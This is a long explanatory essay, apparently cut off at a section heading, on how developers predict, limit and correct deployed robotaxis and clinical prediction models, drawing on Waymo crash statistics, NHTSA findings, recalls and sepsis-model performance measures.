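# How Much Control Developers Keep over Deployed Driving and Medical AI

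## What control means for a system already in use

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving, either within stated conditions or everywhere. A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has, or will develop, a condition such as sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Both are in ordinary use. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) draws on the more than 200 million miles that the company's robotaxis have driven with no human at the wheel. Hospitals run prediction models on patients' records to identify those who may be getting worse.

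The developer of such a system builds and updates it, and the operator runs it from day to day. Waymo is both. In medicine, a company usually builds the model and a hospital runs it, so those who notice a fault often work for a different organisation from those who can repair it.

Control over a system already in use is the ability to predict, limit and correct what it does. Predicting means knowing roughly how the system will behave in a given setting and how often it will go wrong there. Limiting means keeping the system out of settings it handles badly, as when a robotaxi company closes a flooded road to its cars or a hospital runs a model only on adult wards. Correcting means changing the system after a failure so that the failure does not recur. These abilities depend on one another. A developer can't set sensible limits on driving in heavy rain without some prediction of how rain affects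 the sensors, and every correction changes the system slightly, so some of the old predictions may no longer hold.

### Control and oversight

Policy documents often use "oversight" to mean control. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reviewed the literature on both terms and found that writers on AI regularly confuse them. The paper defines control as operational action taken before or during use, and oversight as either governance or something that happens after the event, such as an audit, an accident report or a lawsuit. For example, a cap on the dose an infusion pump can deliver is control, while an inquiry into an overdose is oversight. Oversight can prevent harm only through control, so an alarm that flags strange behaviour protects people only if the person who hears it can step in.

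The boundary between control and oversight depends on how one defines the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. A manager can describe the inspector as oversight of the line, or describe the line and inspector together as one system with a control inside it. A nurse who reads a model's alerts can also be described either way. Correction is hard to classify too. Manheim and Homewood class the patching of past wrong decisions as remedial oversight, but a software update installed tonight is a control for the passenger who boards tomorrow, because it changes what the system does next. Finding the fault is still oversight.

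According to Manheim and Homewood, control requires a known system, defined limits and sufficient feedback. Where nobody has fully defined the limits in advance, a person has to judge cases as they arise. The requirements for a known system and feedback come from control theory, particularly Rudolf Kalman's work of 1960. In the simplest case, an engineer writes the behaviour of a machine as dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where x is the machine's state, u is the input the engineer can choose, and A and B are fixed arrays of numbers that describe how the machine responds. The engineer must know A and B to calculate whether some choice of inputs can bring the machine to any desired state.

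A fuel-injection pump, one of Manheim and Homewood's examples, meets these conditions. It has few variables, and engineers can state its limits as numbers. It also runs far too fast for a human to supervise. A car in city traffic does not meet them, because its surroundings include people whose behavior nobody can describe with equations. Manheim and Homewood conclude that designing controls to limit failures "will be impossible" where the context changes or nothing constrains the scope of action.

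That conclusion is strong for a conceptual paper with no measurements of deployed systems, and robotaxis do operate. It is more convincing as a claim about degree. Testing teaches developers more about a system, a narrower setting makes its limits easier to define, and logging adds feedback. This is one reason developers of driving systems specify an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which they designed the system.

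Manheim and Homewood also show that a change of use can easily undo a control that once worked. If a car's safety plan requires an adult to take over in heavy rain, that protection is lost when only children are aboard. A car that pulls over and waits for instructions needs someone to notice that it has stopped, but there may be nobody inside during a delivery.

### From sensor data to motion

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recounts that engineers traditionally built driving software as a chain of separate programs for perception, prediction, planning and control. In such a chain, a perception program could score well at detecting objects yet hardly help the planner. Much of the driving behaviour also came from hand-written rules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) points out that the range of possible road situations is practically endless, so engineers could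 spend years adding rules for rare cases. End-to-end learning instead trains one model on the whole task, adjusting all its internal numbers together to reduce the error in the final driving.

Waymo's system falls between these designs. The steps below follow Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) and a later company post, except the last, which is based on common engineering practice.

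1. Cameras, lidar and radar take measurements. Lidar, which times the return of laser pulses, gives the shape of the surroundings. Camera images carry the colours of traffic lights and the text of signs, and radar measures speed even through rain or fog. A detailed stored map serves as a further input.
2. A neural network combines these readings over time. It produces a list of objects, such as cars and cyclists, along with "embeddings", which are rows of numbers whose meaning comes from training and not from an engineer's definition.
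3. A slower model that handles images and language, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, adds signals about unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, its signal can prompt a detour.
4. Another network predicts what other road users will do and generates possible trajectories for the car.
5. A separate validation layer checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if the plan breaks a limit or risks a collision.
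6. Control software turns the accepted trajectory into commands for steering, brakes and motor.

Steps 2 to 4 are learned almost entirely from data. An older program might have described each vehicle with fixed fields for its type, speed and turn signal. Waymo's model instead learns how to represent each object, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Step 5 appears to limit this learned behaviour with written rules based on traffic laws and physical constraints, but it is partly learned too. Waymo describes the validation layer as "AI-based" and says that it uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards and penalties. Engineers can read a written speed limit in the code, but they need to test a learned checker, much as they test the planner it checks. Waymo does not explain in its posts how the work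 is divided between written and learned checks.

Waymo's largest models are too big to run in a car, so the company trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour and uses those in the cars that carry passengers. Waymo reports that the student models retain the performance of the large ones, but this is the company's assessment of its own system.

### From patient record to alert

A clinical prediction model has a much simpler output, a single number. Software first pulls items from the patient's electronic record, such as age, pulse, blood pressure, laboratory results and perhaps earlier diagnoses. Written rules convert the units, determine which readings are recent enough to use and fill in missing values. The model then combines the items into a score. In logistic regression, one of the oldest and most common methods, the score is a weighted sum, s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …,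 where each x is an item from the record and each b is a weight. The formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into a probability.

A hypothetical patient with a score of −2 has a risk of about 12%. A blood test then shows raised lactate, a possible sign that tissues are short of oxygen. This adds 1.2 to the score and raises the risk to about 31%. If the hospital has set its alert threshold at a predicted risk of 20%, the software now sends a message to a nurse or doctor. Newer models replace the weighted sum with decision trees or neural networks, but the other steps are much the same.

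Only the weights come from data. The developer's statistical software picks them so that the predicted risks fit what happened to past patients. People choose the rest, including the threshold, which a hospital can change without altering the model. Lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% catches more of the patients who are ill, but it also interrupts staff more often over patients who are not.

People also choose what the model predicts, and a poor choice can cause harm that the model's accuracy won't reveal. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) describes healthcare algorithms that predicted costs without bias, but whose users treated those costs as a measure of how ill people were. Minority groups with worse access to care had spent less, so patients from those groups could look healthier than they were.

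A driving system acts on its output within a fraction of a second, whereas a clinical model's output has no effect until a person responds to it, which leaves time for judgement. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) treat that judgement as real only if a physician who disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion can change the result and the change takes effect. Their test covers the physician's authority to overrule the tool, but not whether the physician is paying attention. Manheim and Homewood note that infusion pumps have fixed dose ranges and constant human monitoring, but that errors can still get through because of alert fatigue, the habit of ignoring alarms after too many of them.

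### Who is driving

Whether a car has a human supervisor depends on its level of automation. SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard in wide official use, defines six levels by the roles of the human and the system. Level 0 is ordinary driving. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, but the human is still the driver and must watch the road throughout. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describes all three levels as "You Drive, You Monitor". At Level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 it drives within a limited area without needing anyone to take over, and at Level 5 it does so everywhere. Only Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems; "driver assistance" usually means Levels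 1 and 2.

Waymo's robotaxis operate at Level 4. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), despite its name, is a driver-assistance system. *Musk sees unsupervised Tesla FSD worldwide in 2027* (2026) reports that the system had 1.74 million paying customers in the third quarter of 2026. The Dutch vehicle authority, which approved Tesla's system in April, says the driver remains responsible.

The SAE levels describe the role a design gives the human, not how the human behaves. Someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver in SAE's terms. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), NHTSA's account of its investigation into Tesla's older Level 2 system, Autopilot, shows how far behavior can depart from the assigned role. Investigators could determine how long an attentive driver would have had the hazard in view in 109 frontal crashes, and in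 59 of them it was five seconds or more. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. The figures cover only crashes, so they cannot show how often an alert driver prevented one, and they predate Tesla's December 2023 recall. They do show that a developer who relies on a human to limit what the system does has to predict that human's attention as well as the software's behavior.

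### Locked models in a changing world

Many deployed models are locked, meaning they do not change in use until the developer releases a new version. A locked model gives the same risk estimate each time it is given the same patient record. Waymo's cars collect data constantly, but the company says it trains improved software in simulation and puts it on the road only after its safety process has cleared it. Under US medical regulation, developers can also get certain later changes authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Locking makes prediction easier because the system in use is the one people tested, but the conditions in which it is used can still change.

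Distribution shift is a difference between the data a developer used to build a model and the data the model receives in use. Shen and colleagues distinguish shifts in the inputs, in the relationship between inputs and outputs, and in the objective. When a hospital starts to admit older patients, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, even if a patient of a given age and pulse has the same risk as before. When a new treatment makes a laboratory result less dangerous, the probability of an outcome given the inputs, P(y | x), changes, but a locked model still gives the old, higher risk for the same record. The objective shifts when the hospital wants to use the model for a different purpose, such as early warning instead of confirmation.

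Some shifts in a deployed system's inputs are harmless. Shen and colleagues mention that newer cars may accelerate differently and that fashions in car colour change. The change in acceleration matters to software that predicts traffic, but the change in colour probably should not. They consider telling relevant shifts from irrelevant ones an open problem. Their account covers AI systems in general and offers no clinical trials of monitoring. Software can easily flag unusual inputs once somebody has specified what counts as unusual, but watching many measures at once leads to both false alarms and missed problems.

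A change in P(y | x) is harder to catch because detecting it requires comparing the model's predictions with what happened to the patients. The hospital has those outcomes, but the company that built the model may not.

### Who holds which power

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, argue that the responsibility assigned to a person should match that person's ability and authority to control the system. Applying that principle requires knowing who has which powers, which varies a good deal between arrangements. The medical rows below describe typical contracts, and individual ones differ.

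| Arrangement | Who can see failures | Who can restrict use | Who can update the software | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-run robotaxi | The company, from its fleet's data | The company; regulators | The company | The company, for one car or the whole fleet; regulators, by suspending a permit |
| Privately owned car | The owner; the maker, where the car sends data | The driver, by choosing when to use the system; the maker, through software settings; regulators | The maker | The driver, in a car with manual controls; the maker, through software |
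| Vendor's model in a hospital | The hospital; the vendor, if the hospital shares data | The hospital, by ward, patient group or threshold; the vendor, through the stated use | The vendor, often on a date the hospital agrees | The hospital; the vendor, if it hosts the model |
| Hospital's own model | The hospital | The hospital | The hospital, while it keeps the staff to do so | The hospital |
| Medical product on another company's base model | The hospital; the product's developer, through logs and complaints | The hospital; the product's developer; the base model's supplier, through its terms | The product's developer for its own part; the supplier for the base model | The hospital; the product's developer; the supplier, if it hosts the base model |

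A robotaxi company comes closest to full control over its system after deployment, though state and local officials can also restrict its cars. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that let the state's Department of Motor Vehicles limit a company's fleet size and the locations, speeds and weather in which its cars can drive. Local emergency officials can also tell a company to clear an area, and it must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. In November 2026, the department barred Waymo from California's freeways after its cars had entered active construction zones, and Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the country. Waymo could take its cars off freeways well before it could fix how they drove there. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway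 lanes, manual traffic control* reported that the company was still working on the software remedy on 20 November.

Makers have limited knowledge of what happens to privately owned cars. Tesla gets crash data only if the car has a mobile connection and its antenna survives, and it largely receives data only for crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. NHTSA found that just 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag deployment, and that Tesla was unaware of some Autopilot crashes, including severe ones. Most of the other makers that NHTSA asked relied mainly on customer claims to learn of crashes. Makers' power to change the cars is much less limited. *Musk sees unsupervised Tesla FSD worldwide in 2027* reports that in November 2026 the Dutch authority approved Tesla's request to cut the margin that drivers can set above the detected speed limit from 50% to 10%.

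Tesla's Cybercab gives its maker still more control. The two-seater has no steering wheel or pedals, so the owner cannot take over the driving. Tesla began taking orders from selected private buyers in November 2026. Mint's *Tesla opens sales of autonomous Cybercab for ‘select’ customers* reports that the car will run only where Tesla's own robotaxi service operates, and only with a monthly subscription. On 3 December, Tesla had not finished the software that lets an owner rescue a stuck car, according to Levin's *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*.

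A developer may build its product on a base model, a general-purpose model from another supplier, and that supplier may never learn how patients fared. The developer can change its own instructions, filters and thresholds, but it often knows little about the data behind the base model. Shen and colleagues note that transparency about this data is limited. If the supplier hosts the model, it can replace or retire a version on which the developer has tested its product, and the developer then has to test again. If the supplier has released the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, the developer can keep a fixed copy indefinitely. However, the supplier then generally has no oversight of what others do with the model, as Manheim and Homewood observe, and further training can remove its safeguards.

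## Predicting how a driving system will behave

Before a robotaxi company removes the human from the driver's seat, it needs to predict how often its cars will crash and which situations they will handle badly. Researchers can now estimate the crash rate fairly well, at least for Waymo. The situations are much harder to identify in advance, and Waymo has discovered several of them only after its cars handled them badly on the road.

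### Testing before release

Developers do much of their early testing in simulation. They take a recorded or invented situation, let the software drive a virtual car through it and count the collisions. They can repeat the scene thousands of times with small changes, such as a cyclist who sets off half a second later. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and substituted its software for each driver. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of them when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

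Those crashes came from human mistakes, though, and software will easily avoid many of these, such as speeding and drunk driving. Police files from before robotaxis include no crashes caused by mistakes that only software makes. In March 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, ran into the back of an articulated bus. *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an IEEE Spectrum essay by a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, reports Cruise's explanation that a model had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and had discarded lidar data that gave the right position. A simulation would have exposed this fault only if it included an articulated bus.

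Developers therefore build scenario libraries, which are large collections of situations from driving logs, crash records and engineers' own ideas, and run each new version of the software through them. No library is complete, since a road scene with just ten features and five possible values for each would have almost ten million combinations. I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised a method that developers can use to estimate how much they are missing. If a fleet has recorded N unusual events, and N₁ of them are the only example of their type, the chance that the next unusual event is of a new type is roughly N₁/N. With 100,000 events and 2,000 one-offs, that is 2%. The estimate depends on how finely engineers divide events into types, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the new types will be.

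Closed-course tests expose a real car to dummies and staged hazards. They can reveal errors in the simulator, such as a stopping distance on wet surfaces that is shorter than the real car's. But staff can stage only a limited number of scenes, and everyone on the track knows in advance what is planned.

Supervised driving on public roads is unscripted, but a trained specialist sits at the wheel and takes over if something looks wrong. To find out what the car would have done, engineers have to go back to the simulator, and its model of how other people behave may be wrong. Only driverless miles show how the cars perform without a specialist ready to take over, and by then the public is exposed to the risk. Driverless miles also come only from places where the company already operates. Waymo notes that the cities in its published comparison have no appreciable snowfall, so its record there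 can't show how the cars would handle a northern winter.

### The rule of three

How much does a clean record prove? Suppose that a car has the same small probability p of a fatal crash on every mile, and that what happens on one mile does not affect the next. The probability of driving n miles without a fatal crash is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on p, one looks for the value at which a record that clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

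(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%.

In 2016 the American research institute RAND used this reasoning to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Americans were then dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Setting 3/n equal to that rate, where n is the number of miles driven without a death, gives n ≈ 275 million. RAND calculated that a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate would take far longer than showing that it is below a given limit. An estimate within 20% of the true rate needs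 about 96 deaths, because the relative error of a count k is about 1.96/√k at 95% confidence. At the human rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo's published total reached 271.3 million driverless miles at the end of June 2026, so it has almost certainly passed RAND's lower figure since. If there had been no deaths over those miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles. At the end of 2025, after 170 million miles, it would have been 1.8. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014, so even a record with no deaths would only just have become long enough to show that Waymo's rate was no higher.

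The upper bound of 3/n assumes that there have been no deaths. Waymo does not publish fatal crashes as a separate category because, it says, it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. A single death would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.7 per 100 million miles.

The choice of human crash rate matters just as much. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, describes a Waymo study of the 50 most populous US urban areas, which found that drivers on surface streets in Memphis had fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston. By the rule of three, a company would need 8.4 times as many miles without a fatal crash to show that its system matches Boston's drivers as to show that it matches Memphis's.

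A closer comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in Waymo's cities, excluding freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, which is higher than the national death rate partly because a crash between two cars counts twice. At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's 271 million miles would have had about six fatal crashes. If Waymo had had two, a count that low would occur by chance at the human rate about 6% of the time, so the comparison would still fall just short of the usual standard of proof.

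### Waymo's record against human drivers

Because deaths are so rare, researchers mostly compare injuries and airbag deployments. The newest peer-reviewed comparison is Waymo's own *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues. It covers 127 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to September 2025. The researchers combined crash records with hourly traffic data to work out how often humans crash at each time of day. Between midnight and 4 a.m., the human crash rate was two to five times the average on weekdays and roughly three to six times on weekends.

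Waymo's cars do an unusually large share of their driving at night and in dense areas. Human drivers with the same driving pattern would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver. Compared with those drivers, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes (95% interval 77% to 88%), 86% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment (80% to 93%) and 90% fewer with a serious or fatal injury (78% to 100%).

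Matching the hours makes the comparison fairer in one way, but it also sets an easier standard for Waymo, since the human crash rate at 2 a.m. includes many drunk drivers. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a taxi would rather know how Waymo compares with a sober professional driver. But Waymo says there are no public crash and mileage data for taxi or ride-hailing drivers that cover a wide range of outcomes. Streetsblog USA (2026) objected that the human standard is far too low. Teoh and colleagues also warn that beating it does not make a car "safe", although they defend it as a measure of how people drive.

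Their study is more independent than Waymo's, but it is a preprint and covers only about 50 million driverless miles, up to the end of 2024. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contact, while human drivers often don't report real crashes. The three researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of 977 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. After removing events such as scrapes in car parks, they had 736 crashes, 159 of which were possibly worth reporting. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these. The table compares their rate per mile with the rate for human drivers, where 1 means no difference.

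| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate ÷ human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Waymo hits the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Another vehicle hits Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Side impact or angled collision | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
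| Collision with a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

The overall reduction is 68%, and the evidence is strongest for crashes in which Waymo's car would have run into something. These figures don't fit the older IEEE Spectrum essay, which put the rate of rear-end collisions for self-driving cars at about twice the human rate. The study's three cyclist crashes are consistent with anything from a large improvement to a large deterioration. Waymo's later total is more informative. Over 271 million miles, Waymo counted nine crashes that injured a cyclist, compared with 65 expected from its human benchmark, and seven that injured a pedestrian, compared with 93 expected.

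The human benchmark is the least certain part of all these comparisons. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's website puts it at 6.71. The IIHS figure uses police records for the whole urban area. Waymo gives more weight to the streets its cars use most and adds an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that allowance, the overall human rate on Waymo's website would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to about 74%. Waymo's figures for serious injuries and airbag deployments include no such allowance and still show reductions of 95% and 82%, so under-reporting cannot explain most of the difference between Waymo and human drivers.

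Another complication is that about half of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty robotaxi, which had nobody inside to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated how much this matters once a crash has happened. Injuries occurred in 28% of a sample of 167 driverless crashes, compared with 66% of human ones. Among occupied driverless cars, the figure was 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the apparent gap in severity. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This answers the objection well for crash rates, but not for claims about how mild the crashes are.

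Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo. Property-damage claims were 88% lower and bodily-injury claims 92% lower than for human drivers. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, they were still 86% and 90% lower, so the newness of Waymo's vehicles explains little of its advantage.

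### The missing miles of other companies

None of these rates applies to Tesla, Amazon's Zoox or the Chinese robotaxi companies. US rules require companies to report certain crashes but not the distance they drive. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage but the other companies in the federal data do not, so outsiders cannot calculate those companies' crash rates.

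Jang partly got around this by comparing the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share. This method covers every company that files US reports, but Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes in the sample. A company could also have the same mix as Waymo even if its cars crashed ten times as often.

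Jang used a language model to read the companies' descriptions, and its errors are a reason to be cautious about that kind of evidence. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The model reached the same conclusion in only seven of them, apparently because it followed the operator's account. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points to analyze rear-end crashes.

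Predicting how Tesla's driverless cars will behave requires separate driverless mileage, with crashes counted by the same definition that researchers apply to Waymo. Tesla's total mileage would not be enough, because the crash record of its supervised system measures the software and the driver together. Chinese companies would need to supply the same data, along with human crash rates for the Chinese cities where they operate. Teoh et al. and Jang used US reports, which do not cover crashes on Chinese roads.

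### Why a good average can miss a particular failure

On 30 April 2026 Waymo filed a recall of 3,791 robotaxis because the software could slow a car on a faster road but still let it drive into standing water. The Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reports that the filing followed an incident in San Antonio, where a car entered an impassable flooded road. Waymo's overall crash rate was excellent at the time and did not reveal this fault.

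A driving system can fail every time in a rare situation with little effect on its overall crash rate. Waymo's figures imply about 182 injury crashes in 271 million miles, compared with the 1,023 its benchmark predicts. Suppose a certain situation arises once every million miles, the software always gets it wrong, and one mistake in fifty injures somebody. The fault would then cause about five of the 182 crashes, and removing it would improve the reduction in crashes relative to the benchmark by only half a percentage point.

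To predict how the cars will handle floods, a developer has to count the flooded roads they have met, not the miles they have driven. If the fleet had met 30 flooded roads and stopped safely at all of them, its failure rate could still be as high as about 10% by the rule of three. That rule also assumes independent trials, but a storm presents every robotaxi in a city with the same problem on the same evening. Because the robotaxis all run much the same software, their decisions would vary less than those of human drivers.

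Waymo's trouble on freeways had a similar pattern. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that three Waymo cars entered the same closed construction zone on Route 101. Waymo said its recent encounters with construction zones there had involved no injuries or collisions, so they would not have raised its crash rate. Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways anyway. The newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the company's crash rate per million miles was falling.

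A freeway can become difficult for software when a construction crew closes a lane with cones. Experience with human drivers would not have predicted this weakness, since in the study that Awan describes, people had fatal crashes 2.3 times as often per mile on surface streets as on freeways. Quartz (2026) reports a broader objection from analysts that Waymo's miles come only from urban roads the company had mapped beforehand. The record is good evidence about more driving of that kind but much weaker evidence about any other driving.

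Credibility weighting is a standard actuarial method for this problem, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* applies it to robotaxis that move into new conditions. In its simplest form, the expected rate is Z × (the company's own past rate) + (1 − Z) × (a benchmark rate), where Z lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the new conditions differ more from the old. Waymo has published rates of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its own cars and 3.77 for human drivers. With Z at 0.7, an insurer would expect about 1.6 in the new conditions. To use the formula, the insurer must state explicitly how far the old record carries over, but choosing Z is still a matter of judgement. The human benchmark may also be a poor fallback, because software can do worse than people in situations it has never encountered.

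### New software and old miles

Waymo changed its software and hardware repeatedly over the 271 million miles, and its statistics pool the versions. The company says that dividing the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group for reliable comparisons, and that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown so quickly. Both points are fair, but a pooled rate changes slowly after a bad release. If a new version had three times the old crash rate and accounted for 5% of the miles, the overall rate would rise by only 10%.

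Testing each new version from scratch on the road is a practical way to show that it causes fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, but not that it is as safe as its predecessors. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. By the rule of three, a new version would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it was better than that. Waymo's total rose from just over 220 million miles in March, according to Quartz, to 271 million a quarter later, or about four million miles a week. At that rate, the whole fleet could drive 14 million miles in less than a month. But Waymo's figures imply only three serious-injury crashes in the 271 million miles. To show that it was as good as its predecessors, a new version would have to drive about that far again without one. This would take well over a year, and the company would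 probably have replaced the version by then.

Miles driven by earlier releases still provide some evidence about the developer. Teoh and colleagues compare their 68% reduction with earlier estimates of 64% for Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, and 55% for Waymo itself. They infer that the company has maintained its level of safety as the technology changed. On this view, each release tests Waymo's engineering and testing process, and a long run of good releases makes the next one more likely to be good. But there are far fewer releases than miles. Thirty releases without a serious deterioration would only put an upper bound of about 10% on the chance that the next release brings one, and even that figure assumes that the next release resembles the earlier ones.

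A move to end-to-end learning makes that assumption less reliable. In a chain of separate programs, an engineer can change how the car chooses lanes without touching the pedestrian detector, so earlier tests of the detector still apply. In a single end-to-end network, extra training on roundabouts might alter how the car brakes for a dog, so the developer has to test the braking again. The network may also not produce a list of detected objects for engineers to inspect after a mistake. With learned driving in general, according to the IEEE Spectrum essay, a car can behave very differently on the same stretch of road at different times of day, perhaps because of the angle of the sun.

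After an update, less of the earlier test evidence still applies to an end-to-end system than to one built from separate programs. This doesn't make end-to-end systems less safe, and tests of them cover the driving that passengers actually get. With Waymo's mixed design, engineers can still test some parts individually.

Developers respond mainly by repeating the cheap tests in full and the expensive ones in stages. They can replay old logs and the whole scenario library with the new software, which quickly shows whether it has lost an ability the old version had. Replay becomes less reliable once the new software makes a different choice. If it edges forward where the old version waited, the log can't show whether a cyclist would have stopped, so the simulator has to generate the cyclist's reaction. Some developers also run new software in "shadow mode", in which it receives live sensor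 data and plans a route but does not steer. Shadow mode has the same limitation, because other road users react to what the car actually does rather than to what the new software plans.

Waymo says it checks every candidate release against acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving behaviour and the way the company operates it. It later uses crash statistics to check whether that process works. It releases larger changes in stages, starting with a specialist or only employees in the car. In July 2026 Waymo was testing its software in a new Hyundai model with a specialist aboard. In Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa it was preparing to drive without a specialist, at first carrying only its own employees. A staged release limits how many people a new fault can reach and gives the company time to notice common problems. A fault that appears once in ten million miles will usually go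 unnoticed, because the cars drive too few miles during the stages to encounter it.

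## Predicting how a medical model will perform in a new hospital

Developers of clinical prediction models usually have to predict how a model will perform in hospitals run by other organisations. They can measure its accuracy on patients whose records they have, but a new hospital has different patients, and its staff test, treat and record illness in their own way.

The best-documented example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with the electronic record software that Epic sells to a large share of American hospitals. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan found that the model did much worse in their hospital than Epic had reported. Both results came from real measurements, and explaining why they differ takes a few definitions.

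### Measures of performance

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag. Lowering the alert threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, matters most to a nurse who has to respond to them.

Positive predictive value depends heavily on prevalence, which is how common the condition is. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. In a hospital where 10% of patients have the condition, 100 of every 1,000 are ill, and the model flags 80 of them. It also flags 90 of the 900 who are not ill, so 80 of its 170 alerts are correct, or 47%. In a hospital where only 2% have the condition, it flags 16 of the 20 who are ill and 98 of the 980 who are not. Now just 14% of the alerts are correct.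 In general:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The model has the same sensitivity and specificity in both hospitals, but nurses in the second get six false alerts for every correct one.

Discrimination is a model's ability to give higher scores to patients who have or will develop the condition than to those who won't. Researchers usually measure it with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. If two ill patients score 30 and 12, and three others score 20, 9 and 5, the ill patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.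 An AUC of 0.63 does not mean a model is right about 63% of patients, although TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes the Michigan result roughly that way.

A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk have the condition. A model can rank patients well and still get their risks wrong. In the logistic regression described earlier, a patient with a score of −2 had a risk of about 12%. In a hospital where the illness is rarer, the correct constant b₀ might be 1 lower, which would put the same patient's risk at about 5%. The order of the patients would not change, so the AUC would stay the same, but a model with the old constant would overstate everyone's risk.

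A model can also predict too few cases in a new hospital. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* reports that a model for primary care patients had an AUC of 0.80 in a Dutch teaching hospital, but that 1.4 times as many patients had sepsis as the model predicted.

### The first Epic Sepsis Model

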